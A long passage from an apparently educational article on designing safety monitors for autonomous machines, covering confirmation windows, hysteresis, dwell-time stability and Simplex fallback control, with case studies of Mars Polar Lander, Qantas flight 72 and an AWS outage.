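The false-alarm rate sets a minimum for the number of confirming windows. The maximum depends on how soon the fault can do harm. If a window lasts $W$, the system needs a time $R$ to reach safety after the transition, and harm follows a time $H$ after the change, then

$$kW + R < H$$

A detection delay counted in samples means little without the sampling rate. In one example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the detector needs 60 samples to detect the change, which is two months with daily samples and one second at 60 samples per second. Reacting sooner would have caused a false alarm at sample 112. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on what can happen in the meantime. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) makes the same point about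 attacks on computer-controlled physical systems, where the expected damage depends directly on the detector's performance.

A single confirmation setting would not suit every rule in the robot's monitor. If a person steps out from behind a shelf and is two seconds from being hit, there is no time to wait for even one one-minute window, so the robot has to act as soon as the limit on distance from people is crossed. A gradually wearing wheel may take hours to cause an accident, so a rule for drift can require several windows of confirmation.

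A system that must act at once can still check more than one reading. A distance sensor may produce dozens of readings a second, so checking three of them can filter out an electrical glitch in well under a tenth of a second. The same inequality applies, with readings in place of windows.

Meeting the inequality is necessary but does not guarantee a transition in time, because $kW$ is only the shortest possible confirmation time. At a 10% error rate, three windows in a row can confirm a fault in three minutes but take 22 on average. At a 15% error rate, two in a row take 2.3 minutes on average, but about 11% of faults take more than three minutes and about 3% take more than four. If a late transition could injure someone, the designer should allow for the slow cases.

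Sometimes the budget allows fewer windows than the false-alarm target requires. Shortening the windows helps little, because each one then contains less evidence. If the robot halved its window, scoring 50 decisions every half minute with a limit of seven errors, a healthy window would still raise an alarm about 1.2% of the time. At 15% errors, only 64% of windows would raise one, instead of 90%. Two alarms in a row would then take about 2.0 minutes instead of 2.3, saving only about 20 seconds, and false alarms would come twice as often.

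It may help more to require extra confirmation only for more disruptive responses. A single alarm could put the robot in drift mode, which slows it slightly, and a second alarm in a row could put it in safe mode. The robot would then become more cautious within about a minute of a severe fault, and it would stop unnecessarily only about once every five days, provided that alarms don't cluster.

### Mars Polar Lander

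The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 probably involved a confirmation period too short to filter out a disturbance known from tests. The lander had to shut down its descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it could tip over. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs detected contact. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and accepted a touchdown when one sensor gave two positive readings in a row.

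The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt could briefly trigger the sensors. According to *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a review board report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, these false signals lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average in tests. A signal under 10 milliseconds could never span two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always did. Between those lengths, the outcome depended on when the readings were taken.

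To prevent this, the engineers had specified in the system requirements that the software should not use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, a threshold first set at 12 metres and later at 40. However, the separate requirements document for the software omitted this rule. The program therefore began evaluating the sensors long before landing, and it stored a positive result without clearing it.

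The board reconstructed what would have followed:

1. The legs unfold, a sensor gives two positive readings in a row, and the software stores a touchdown for that leg.
2. The signal dies away, but the stored result stays.
3. About a minute later the radar detects an altitude of 40 metres. The software checks for faulty sensors by looking for any that are still positive. The sensor is now quiet, so it passes as healthy.
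4. The software finds a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, and shuts down the engines.
5. The lander, descending at about 13 metres per second, falls the remaining 40 metres and hits the ground at roughly 20 to 22 metres per second.

Requiring more readings to confirm touchdown could have left no time for the shutdown. A false signal lasting 33 milliseconds can cover four readings, so the software would have needed five. After a real touchdown, the fifth reading can come as late as 50 milliseconds after contact, which is the entire time allowed for the shutdown. No number of readings would have satisfied both requirements, so the lander needed the lost rule that told it to disregard the sensors at high altitude. The next lander's engineers corrected the program by adding one line that clears the stored result at every cycle.

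Several tests came close to exposing the error. During a leg deployment test in June 1998, a wiring mistake kept the sensor signals from reaching the software. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. Another test simulated a sensor stuck on, which the software handled correctly, but nobody tested a signal that came and went. The fault emerged only after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway.

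The JPL board considered a premature shutdown likely if the lander was still healthy when it began its final descent. In each of two further deployment tests with the next lander, at least one of the three legs produced a long enough signal. But Mars Polar Lander sent no telemetry during its descent, so nobody can prove that a premature shutdown caused its loss.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the manoeuvre to how the computers handled brief errors in one measurement.

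That measurement was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it is too large, the wing stalls, so the computers lower the nose automatically. Three units supplied a value each, and the computers compared them 25 times a second. Two rules dealt with a value that strayed too far from the middle one:

- If it strayed for more than one second without a break, the computers rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.
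- If it came from unit 1 or 2, whose average the computers normally used, they put the last good average in its place for 1.2 seconds.

The first rule requires a run of about 25 readings, and the second covers the gap until the first gives a result. The combination works well for a persistent error. The computers reject the unit after one second and continue with the other two when the 1.2 seconds are over.

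On flight 72, unit 1 sent short spikes. The first spike started the 1.2-second period but ended before the one-second rule could reject the unit. When the period ended, the computers accepted the next values without comparing them with the middle value and without the usual limit on sudden changes. Unit 1 was sending a second spike at that moment. It reported 50.6 degrees while unit 2 reported 2.3, so the average jumped to about 26 degrees and the computers reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall.

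The aircraft pitched down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. It did not respond to the captain for about two seconds, and lost 690 feet before returning to its altitude. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

Airbus told the investigators that the period was set at 1.2 seconds because this was the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old value while manoeuvring. The computers therefore had to obtain a fresh value when the period ended, and the designers made sure that a second period could not start without one. But the deadline did not make the new value reliable, and the computers could have compared it with the values from the other two units before using it. They would then have needed a safe response for a value that failed the comparison.

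Airbus had redesigned the algorithm after a test flight in December 1991, when two sensors on the same side of an aircraft were briefly wrong at the same time and outvoted the correct one. In the redesign, Airbus considered how a single unit might fail, including through spikes or a steadily growing error, but did not identify the case of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The investigators thought a systematic check of all types of input in each mode, and especially in the transitions between modes, would probably have found this case.

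Flight 72 was the only known case of this pattern in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, which kept the risk within the certification limit for an event of this severity. The same unit had sent spikes for about half an hour on a flight in 2006 without affecting the aircraft's path. On flight 72, the computers also filtered out almost all of the many spikes. Because the flaw had an effect only when spikes came at particular times, a long record without accidents did not rule it out.

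Airbus removed the 1.2-second period in the redesign. The new software also monitors each value for repeated swings and rejects the unit for the rest of the flight if it finds them. The old run rule could miss these swings because it kept no record of a spike after it ended. The manufacturer of the faulty unit also changed one of the unit's self-tests, so that two failures in a row now count as a fault instead of three.

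## How are transition rules written so that a system does not keep switching back and forth?

The simplest rule for changing mode uses one threshold in both directions. Suppose the warehouse robot enters drift mode after any window with 11 or more errors and returns to stable mode after any window with 10 or fewer. If a worn wheel has raised its error rate to 10%, each window has a 42% chance of having 11 or more errors, and high and low windows occur in roughly random order. The robot would change mode after 49% of windows, or about 29 times an hour. Engineers call this rapid, repeated switching flapping.

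Confirming the alarm before entering drift mode reduces flapping but doesn't stop it. If the robot enters drift mode only after two windows in a row with 11 or more errors, but leaves after a single window with 10 or fewer, it still changes mode about 12 times an hour. It also spends over 80% of its time at full speed with a worn wheel, because each stay in drift mode lasts less than two windows on average.

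### Hysteresis

Designers usually prevent repeated switching with hysteresis, which means setting a stricter limit for leaving a mode than for entering it. For example, a thermostat might switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so small fluctuations around 20 do not turn it on or off.

The robot enters drift mode after two consecutive windows with 11 or more errors each, and leaves after five consecutive quiet windows, which have 7 or fewer errors each. A window with 8, 9 or 10 errors never changes the mode, but it restarts the count of quiet windows. The formula for $k$ alarms in a row also gives the average stay in drift mode if $k = 5$ and $q$ is the probability of a quiet window.

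| True error rate | Share of windows with 7 or fewer errors | Average stay in drift mode |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (healthy) | 87% | 8 windows |
| 8% | 45% | 100 windows |
| 10% | 21% | 3,400 windows |

A false alarm slows a healthy robot for about eight minutes. A robot still at 10% errors would stay in drift mode for more than two days if nobody intervened. Both parts of the exit rule contribute to this long stay: the limit of 7 errors per window and the requirement of five such windows in a row. At 10% errors, it takes about 5 windows on average to get a single one with 7 or fewer errors, and about 33 to get five in a row with 10 or fewer.

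Hysteresis works less well when a fault puts the error rate between the two limits. At 8% errors, the robot alternates between about 38 windows in stable mode and 100 in drift mode. If it ran around the clock, it would enter drift mode about ten times a day.

The problem is harder when drift mode changes the metric. Suppose the robot has an error rate of 10% at full speed but 5% at the lower speed of drift mode. It leaves drift mode after about 8 windows, speeds up, and returns to drift mode about 8 windows later. A stricter exit limit would only slow this cycle down, because the robot's readings in drift mode are normal. To stop the cycle, the monitor has to count how often the robot has already entered drift mode.

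### Flapping health checks in a cloud outage

Flapping on a much larger scale contributed to an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services depend on. The failure disrupted launches of new virtual servers and left a backlog of network settings, so some servers went into service before their settings reached them.

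AWS's load balancers spread incoming requests over many machines. A separate subsystem regularly checks each machine. It removes a machine from DNS (the directory that tells clients where to connect) when a check fails, and returns it when the next check succeeds. Because the network settings were incomplete, healthy machines alternately failed and passed these checks, so the subsystem kept removing and returning them.

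The extra work then overloaded the health-check subsystem. Its checks ran late, which triggered an automatic failover that took still more capacity out of service. Customers' connections failed where the remaining capacity could not handle the load. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought all available healthy machines back and resolved the connection errors. They turned automatic failover back on at 2:09 p.m.

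Hysteresis alone might have made this part of the outage worse. Requiring each machine to pass five checks in a row before returning would have reduced switching, but it would also have kept healthy machines out of service for longer when capacity was already short. A single robot can usually switch to a cautious mode when in doubt, but when machines share a load, each one that withdraws leaves more work for the others. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks cause a failover.

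The original DynamoDB failure also involved a guard condition that became false after it was checked. Before applying a new plan for the DNS records, a program checked once that the plan was newer than the previous one. One copy of the program was then unusually delayed, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main record for the region, another copy had applied a much newer plan. The delayed copy didn't repeat its check, so it overwrote the new plan with the old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which left the record empty. A monitor that can run late should therefore check a guard condition again immediately before the transition.

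### Why switching can make a stable system unstable

Frequent switching can also make the robot itself unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose the robot follows a line on the floor, and $x$ is its sideways distance from the line. Two controllers steer it back according to

$$\ddot{x} = -kx - 0.2\,\dot{x}$$

The first term pulls the robot towards the line and the second damps its sideways motion. A firm controller has $k = 10$ and a gentle one has $k = 1$. If the robot starts 1 cm to one side of the line, it overshoots to 0.91 cm on the other side with the firm controller, or 0.73 cm with the gentle one. With either controller, the swings shrink until the robot is on the line.

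Suppose the firm controller steers the robot towards the line and the gentle one takes over as it crosses. The robot reaches the line at 3.0 cm per second, and the gentle controller is slow to stop it, so it swings out to 2.6 cm. If the firm controller takes over again at that point and the pattern repeats, the next swing reaches 6.7 cm. Using the gentle controller on the way in and the firm one on the way out would cut the first swing to about 0.25 cm. The instability therefore comes from the timing of the switches, and a monitor that reacts too late could cause the growing swings even when the rules specify the stable order.

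### How long a system should stay in each mode

The time a system stays in a mode before switching again is called its dwell time, and it needs to be long enough for the controller to undo the disturbance from the last switch. *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) proved that a system switching among stable controllers remains stable if it switches slowly enough on average.

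Their proof gives each controller $p$ an energy function $V_p$, which is zero when the system has settled and positive otherwise. While controller $p$ is in charge, its energy falls at a rate of at least $\lambda$. At a switch from controller $q$ to controller $p$, the energy may jump, but by no more than a factor $\mu$:

$$\frac{dV_p}{dt} \leq -\lambda V_p \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_p(x) \leq \mu V_q(x)$$

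If the system switches $N$ times in a period $T$, its final energy is at most $\mu^N e^{-\lambda T}$ times its initial energy. The switches need not be evenly spaced. Hespanha and Morse require only that $N \leq N_0 + T/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$, the chatter bound, allows for occasional bursts of switching. Substituting this limit gives

$$V(T) \leq \mu^{N_0}\, e^{\left(\frac{\ln\mu}{\tau} - \lambda\right)T}\, V(0)$$

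The exponent is negative, and the energy dies away, whenever

$$\tau > \frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda}$$

Hespanha and Morse proved that a sufficient average dwell time exists. They did not print this formula, but it follows from their conditions. *Stability of switched linear hyperbolic systems by Lyapunov techniques (full version)* (2013) derives a bound for systems whose state varies in space as well as time, and in a special case that bound takes the same form.

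With $\mu = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ per second, the average dwell time must exceed $\ln(4)/0.5$, or about 2.8 seconds. If the system switches every 2 seconds, the energy falls to 37% of its value between switches but can quadruple at each one, so it can grow by 47% per switch. If the system switches every 4 seconds, the energy falls to at most 54% of its previous value with each switch. A system that switches faster than the bound allows may still be stable, but this argument doesn't prove it.

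The robot's drift rules easily satisfy this limit. Entering drift mode takes at least two one-minute windows and leaving takes at least five, so the average dwell time is at least three and a half minutes. The limit matters more for rules that act on individual sensor readings, because those rules could switch control back and forth many times a second.

A stable system can still be unsafe. With a chatter bound of 3, a burst of switching could multiply the energy by $4^3$, or 64, before the robot settles. If energy grows with the square of the distance from the line, the robot could swing eight times as far out as it started and hit a shelf.

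A designer also cannot treat a minimum gap between switches as if it were an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a minimum gap guarantees stability but an average gap of the same length does not. A robot proven stable for switches at least three seconds apart may therefore be unstable when they are three seconds apart on average.

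A fixed minimum dwell time can also be dangerous, because it keeps a failing controller active until the time is up. Hespanha and Morse point out that in nonlinear systems this can let the state grow without limit in a finite time. It is therefore safer to impose a minimum dwell time only on transitions to a less cautious mode.

Hysteresis can keep switching infrequent without a fixed waiting time. Hespanha and Morse analysed a supervisor that continually scores several controllers and switches only when the current one's score is worse than the best by a set factor. They proved that this keeps switching infrequent on average, even when the measurements are noisy. Earlier proofs relied on switching eventually stopping, which noise usually prevents. Their result assumes that one of the supervisor's models matches the real process exactly, which may not be true for a robot with an unforeseen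 fault.

### The robot's transition table

The following table contains all of the robot's transitions. If several guard conditions are true at once, the rule with the lowest number applies.

| Priority | From | Guard condition | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any other mode | A reading breaks a hard limit | Safe |
| 2 | Drift | Two windows in a row have 15 or more errors | Safe |
| 3 | Drift | The robot has spent 60 windows in drift mode | Safe |
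| 4 | Stable | Two windows in a row have 11 or more errors, and the robot has already entered drift mode twice in the past two hours | Safe |
| 5 | Recovery | A test fails | Safe |
| 6 | Stable | Two windows in a row have 11 or more errors | Drift |
| 7 | Drift | Five windows in a row have 7 or fewer errors | Stable |
| 8 | Learning | The monitor has 20 windows, with 140 errors or fewer in total | Stable |
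| 9 | Safe | The release conditions hold and the latch is off | Recovery |
| 10 | Recovery | Every test succeeds | Stable |

The monitor checks hard limits at every sensor reading and the error rules at the end of each window. After every transition, it resets its counts of consecutive windows to zero, so windows from before that transition can't help trigger the next one. Mars Polar Lander's software lacked such a reset. The monitor does not reset its counts of how often the robot has entered drift or safe mode.

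Rule 3 limits the time a robot can spend in drift mode. A healthy robot would almost never reach this limit, while a robot with a 10% error rate would return to stable mode in only about 2% of its visits to drift mode. At an 8% error rate, slightly more than half of the visits end in safe mode, so the time limit alone would stop the robot after about two and a half hours on average. Rule 4 covers a robot whose errors disappear whenever it slows down. When this robot tries to enter drift mode for the third time, after about 40 minutes, it goes into safe mode instead.

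The priorities put the more cautious transition first. If a specification leaves them out, whoever writes the software has to choose them. *MDM* (2012) describes a modelling language that its developers tried on two spacecraft control systems with 17 modes each. The designers had not set priorities among the transitions, so the engineers had chosen them from experience. The language requires a priority for every transition.

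A latch keeps a mode in force until someone resets it. The robot's third entry to safe mode within 24 hours triggers the latch, and only a person who has inspected the robot can reset the latch. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar limit for AI programs that write software. After three automatic repair attempts in one phase of work, the program must hand the problem to a person.

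Some systems latch at the first entry. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes an inspection robot for a nuclear store that slows down above one radiation threshold and stops above a second. Once stopped, it stays there until someone retrieves it. This is simpler than counting entries, but every false alarm requires a retrieval. The warehouse robot can also latch when it is healthy, because three people stepping too close in one day will put it out of service until someone inspects it. The designer could exclude such entries from the count, but the monitor would then have to determine reliably what caused each one.

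The following trace starts in stable mode, on a day when the robot has already been in safe mode twice.

| Window | Errors | Effect on the counts | Mode afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | One high window | Stable |
| 2 | 9 | High count returns to zero | Stable |
| 3 | 13 | One high window | Stable |
| 4 | 11 | Two high windows, so rule 6 applies | Drift |
| 5 | 8 | No quiet window yet | Drift |
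| 6 | 6 | One quiet window | Drift |
| 7 | 7 | Two quiet windows | Drift |
| 8 | 15 | Quiet count returns to zero; one window with 15 or more | Drift |
| 9 | 17 | Two windows with 15 or more, so rule 2 applies | Safe, with latch |

The robot changes mode twice in nine minutes. With a single threshold at 11 errors, it would have changed mode five times over the same windows and ended in drift mode. If a person had stepped too close during window 6, rule 1 would have sent the robot to safe mode at once.

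### Checking the table for gaps, conflicts and loops

Before the robot uses the transition table, engineers need to confirm that it can reach a safe state from every mode, that the table specifies which transition to take when guards overlap, and that the robot cannot keep switching between modes in an endless loop.

Rule 1 can move the robot to safe mode from any other mode, but only when a reading breaks a hard limit. The robot can still get stuck in recovery mode if a test hangs, because the test neither succeeds nor fails and so neither rule 5 nor rule 10 applies. Treating a test that exceeds its time limit as a failure fixes this. Learning mode can also last indefinitely, by design, if the robot makes more than 140 errors in its 20 windows, so the monitor must then call someone.

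Two overlaps between guards matter. Whenever rule 4 applies, rule 6 does too, and the robot goes to safe mode because of the order of priority. Rules 3 and 7 both apply if the fifth quiet window is also the 60th window in drift mode. The robot then goes to safe mode even though its last five windows were quiet. A designer might prefer to swap the priorities of these two rules, but the outcome is clear in either order.

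The shortest loop between stable and drift mode takes seven windows, two with many errors and five quiet ones. Rule 4 stops this loop at the third attempt. A slower loop that repeats every 90 minutes never triggers rule 4, so the table limits how often the robot can switch but does not prevent it from switching forever. Another rule that counts entries over a week would detect the slower loop.

Checking by hand becomes unreliable as tables grow, so engineers use model checking. Starting from the initial state, a model checker follows every possible transition until it finds no new states, whereas testing covers only some of the possible sequences. It checks each state or path against a property, such as "a broken hard limit always leads to safe mode". If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led to the failure. *LLM-based Framework for Generating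 and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (2026) uses a model checker to check two general properties: the system can reach every mode, and it never deadlocks, meaning it never enters a state that no event can change.

The number of states can grow very quickly. Abeywickrama and colleagues' checker needed only 209 states to show that the inspection robot's mode logic has no deadlock and that the same events always produce the same result. The drone model in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) had about 49 million states, which took 76 minutes to explore. One property to check was whether the drone would try to land when its battery was critically low.

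Engineers can reduce the number of states by leaving out detail that the rules don't use. In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl (2003) checked the mode logic of a realistic flight guidance system that was not used commercially. They replaced altitude comparisons with true-or-false inputs, and the checker could then verify all 281 requirements in less than an hour. The checker also found errors that simulation had missed. For the warehouse robot, the 101 possible error counts per window reduce to four classes: 7 or fewer, 8 to 10, 11 to 14, and 15 or more.

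The avionics company Rockwell Collins later applied the method to a real product, the FCS 5000 flight control system for business and regional jets. Miller, in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, reports that its mode logic had 36 modes, 172 events and 488 transitions. The team automatically translated the engineers' diagrams into the model checker's language, so they could repeat the check after every change, and verified properties in seconds. Analysis of an early version found 26 errors, 17 of them through the model checker. The product's engineers judged that testing and inspection could have missed 13 of those 17 and would probably have missed one more. This is a company's account of its own project, and it doesn't show how many of the errors would have remained in the finished product.

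A model checker only checks the properties that engineers specify, so to rule out switching back and forth, they have to specify a limit on switching as a separate property. One property that Abeywickrama and colleagues specify is that every radiation reading leads to the right speed. A robot could satisfy this property and still change speed at every reading if the dose hovers around the first threshold.

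The model must also match the real system. In an early design for the two-spacecraft VISORS mission, one spacecraft sent its mode changes to the other by radio. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) explains that lost or duplicated messages could cause invalid transitions in the receiver. A model that assumed perfect communication would not have shown this. The team found the fault in simulation and changed the design so that the first spacecraft announces transitions in advance and resends lost messages.

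*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes two ways to test the check. Its developers modelled a supervisor with 291 reachable states and deliberately put errors into copies of the model, and the checker found them every time. They also replay recordings of the real program through the model, and a mismatch blocks the next version until someone resolves it. The check covers the supervisor's rules but not the learned components. For the warehouse robot, it could show that two windows with 15 or more errors in drift mode always lead to safe mode, but not that the learned controller will make enough errors to trigger the rule before it causes harm.

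## How does a monitor know that the fallback can still take over?

Switching to safe mode helps only if the fallback controller can still keep the robot safe, given its current position and speed. If the robot is already too close to a shelf to stop in time, it will hit the shelf whichever controller is running. The monitor therefore also needs a rule based on the robot's physical state.

The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches control between a high-performance controller and a simple, verified one. The warehouse robot uses this design, with part of its monitor as the decision module. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still uses Simplex as the run-time safety layer for machines that contain large AI models.

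*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex as a way to upgrade factories and defence systems while they are running. Operators often kept outdated software because a faulty update could stop production. Running the same program on three computers and taking a majority vote doesn't protect against a design error, because every copy contains it. Simplex instead uses two different programs, which may issue different commands as long as both meet the safety requirements. In a demonstration, audience members could insert bugs into the software that balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

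Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting program. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a simple check can confirm that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program takes over. There may be no way to tell whether a controller's command is correct, but the monitor can check whether the command would leave the system in a state that the simple fallback controller can still handle. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the more complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

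### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues require the fallback to keep the system safe for an unlimited time, because there is generally no known limit on how long a recovery takes. The recoverable region is smaller than the set of safe states. For example, a robot half a metre from a shelf and moving towards it at 2 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but it may be unable to stop in time.

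The monitor has to switch before the robot reaches the edge of this region, because it checks only at intervals and the learned controller stays in charge until the next check. Suppose the robot drives towards a shelf at speed $v$, can brake with deceleration $a$, and has a monitor that checks every $T$ seconds. It covers $vT$ before the next check and then needs $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. The learned controller can stay in charge only while the gap $d$ satisfies

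$$d > vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

This assumes that the robot holds its speed until the next check. If the learned controller could accelerate at a rate $b$ in the meantime, the robot would travel further and also need more room to brake:

$$d > vT + \tfrac{1}{2}bT^2 + \frac{(v+bT)^2}{2a}$$

The robot needs 1.0 metre to stop from 2 metres per second if it decelerates at 2 m/s². With a check every 0.1 seconds, the simpler formula gives a switching distance of 1.2 metres. Allowing for an acceleration of 1 m/s² raises that to 1.31 metres.

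Suppose the monitor triggered the fallback only when the gap had shrunk to the braking distance of 1.0 metre. A gap of 1.05 metres would pass the check. By the next check, the robot could be about 0.85 metres from the shelf and moving at 2.1 metres per second. Even under full braking, it would hit the shelf at about 1 metre per second.

Yang and colleagues give a general form of the rule. At each check, the monitor uses the current state and the learned controller's command to calculate every state the system could reach before the next check. The learned controller keeps control only if all of these states are safe and every state possible at the next check is recoverable.

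The proof that this keeps the system safe starts from a recoverable state and shows that, after each successful check, the state at the next check will also be recoverable. If a check fails, the fallback controller takes over immediately, from a state that the previous check has shown to be recoverable. The proof assumes that the command stays the same between checks and that the hardware works.

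### Lyapunov ellipsoids, barrier certificates and reachability

Engineers have three main ways to work out which states are recoverable. They differ mostly in how much they calculate in advance rather than while the system is running.

**Lyapunov ellipsoids.** As in Hespanha and Morse's proof about dwell time, the engineer uses an energy function, here one that falls whenever the fallback controller is running. It is usually $x^\top P x$, where $x$ lists the state variables and $P$ is a matrix of constants. The states with $x^\top P x \leq 1$ form an ellipsoid. If the whole ellipsoid lies within the safe states, the fallback controller can recover from anywhere in it, because the function's value can only fall, which keeps the system inside.

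Suppose the robot follows a line with a shelf half a metre away on each side. Its sideways distance from the line is $y$, and its sideways speed is $w$, which is positive when $y$ is increasing. If the fallback controller steers so that $\dot{w} = -y - w$, a suitable rule in metres and seconds is

$$4.8y^2 + 3.2yw + 3.2w^2 \leq 1$$

Under the fallback controller, the left side changes at a rate of $-3.2(y^2 + w^2)$, so it falls until the robot is on the line. The ellipse just touches $y = 0.5$ and $y = -0.5$, where the shelves are.

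At 0.3 metres from the line and moving away at 0.2 metres per second, the robot scores 0.75 and the learned controller can keep running. At the same distance but moving away at 0.4 metres per second, it scores 1.33 and the monitor switches to the fallback. If it is moving back towards the line at 0.4 metres per second, it scores 0.56. A limit on distance alone would treat all three cases alike. To allow for the time between checks, the monitor should apply the rule to the state predicted for the next check.

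The ellipse can also cause unnecessary switches. If the robot is 0.3 metres out and moving outward at 0.4 metres per second, it would drift to 0.43 metres before the fallback controller brought it back, so this state is recoverable even though it lies outside the ellipse.

A Lyapunov rule takes very little time to compute. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used one to monitor a neural network that balances a pole on a rotating arm. Calculating the score took less than half a microsecond, and the monitor checked it every two milliseconds. When someone pushed the pole hard, the monitor switched to a simple linear controller, which steadied the pole. The monitor also checked for late commands, which was sensible because the network's slowest response took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

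Nesti and colleagues applied the rule to the current state rather than the predicted one, because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. They never saw the pole become unrecoverable between two checks. They also simulated recoveries from the edge of the ellipsoid while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no failures. These results support checking only the current state, but they don't prove that doing so is safe.

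**Barrier certificates.** A barrier certificate is a function $B(x)$ with three properties:

- it is positive in every unsafe state
- it is zero or negative in every starting state
- it never rises while the fallback controller is in charge

A system whose barrier value starts at or below zero therefore can't reach an unsafe state. If the fallback controller has several modes, a jump between them must not raise the value above zero. An ellipsoid rule gives one such function, $x^\top P x - 1$, but a barrier can have other shapes. The system also doesn't have to settle at one point. Yang and colleagues used the method on a water tank whose level keeps rising and falling between two limits.

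Most of the effort comes before the system runs. Yang and colleagues search for the function with optimisation software, which requires the equations to be polynomial and takes some skill to set up. Rounding errors can make the software return a wrong answer, so they check the answer with a second program that looks for a state that violates the conditions.

**Reachability at run time.** The monitor can also calculate, during operation, every state that the system could pass through after a switch to the fallback. It can use the robot's current load or the path ahead instead of worst-case assumptions, which can allow the learned controller more freedom. But the calculation tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The result also includes some states that the system can't reach, usually more of them the further ahead the monitor calculates. If the calculation isn't finished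 by the next check, the monitor has no result to use for that check.

A designer can combine the methods. Yang and colleagues use a barrier certificate for the unlimited time after a switch, and reachability only for the short period before the next check. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues calculate reachability in advance for small cells of the state space and for different curves in the path, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fallback controller. During operation, the monitor only looks up the cells that are safe for the curves ahead. Each lookup took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

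### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the controller, whereas a safety filter corrects each command. At every step, the filter looks for the permitted command $u$ that is closest to the one the learned controller asked for:

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{learned}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that the system stays in a set it can remain in safely}$$

Suppose the robot is moving at 1.6 metres per second, 0.8 metres from a shelf, and the learned controller commands it to speed up. By the simpler braking formula, the robot can hold its current speed for exactly one more period. A filter would block the acceleration and change as little else as possible, so the robot might still steer around the shelf as planned. A Simplex monitor would instead give the fallback controller full control of the robot.

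This makes filters attractive where full switches are disruptive. However, Jäger and colleagues note that a filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period, and for many nonlinear systems nobody can guarantee how long that takes. Sometimes no permitted command exists within the limits of the motors. Near the edge of the safe set, the correction can also turn on and off rapidly, which makes the commands jitter and wears out the motors. Jäger and colleagues are arguing for a Simplex design, which shares some of the difficulty because it needs a valid recoverable region, much as a filter needs a valid safe set.

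Blending the two controllers' commands avoids abrupt changes, but the result can be unsafe even when each command is safe on its own. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, averaging their commands means driving straight into it.

The second experiment by Nesti and colleagues combined a limit on commands with a full stop. A neural network drove a small rover along a corridor about 20 metres long, while a laser scanner measured the distance to walls and obstacles. The safe controller capped the speed at 1.5 and 1 metres per second when a wall or obstacle entered the two outer zones around the rover. If one entered the innermost zone, the controller stopped the rover until an operator acknowledged the stop. The researchers set the zones by experiment rather than from equations because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. The rover stopped in time when they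 drove it towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the system ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds of detecting the box. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't give a failure rate.

### When the model is wrong

The most serious objection to these guarantees is that they apply to a model of the machine. Experiments by Jäger and colleagues show how much the model and the machine can differ. Their delivery robot had to stay within one metre of its path while they injected faults that reversed the main controller's steering. The monitor predicted where each command would take the robot and switched to a fallback controller if the command would lead somewhere no fallback could recover from.

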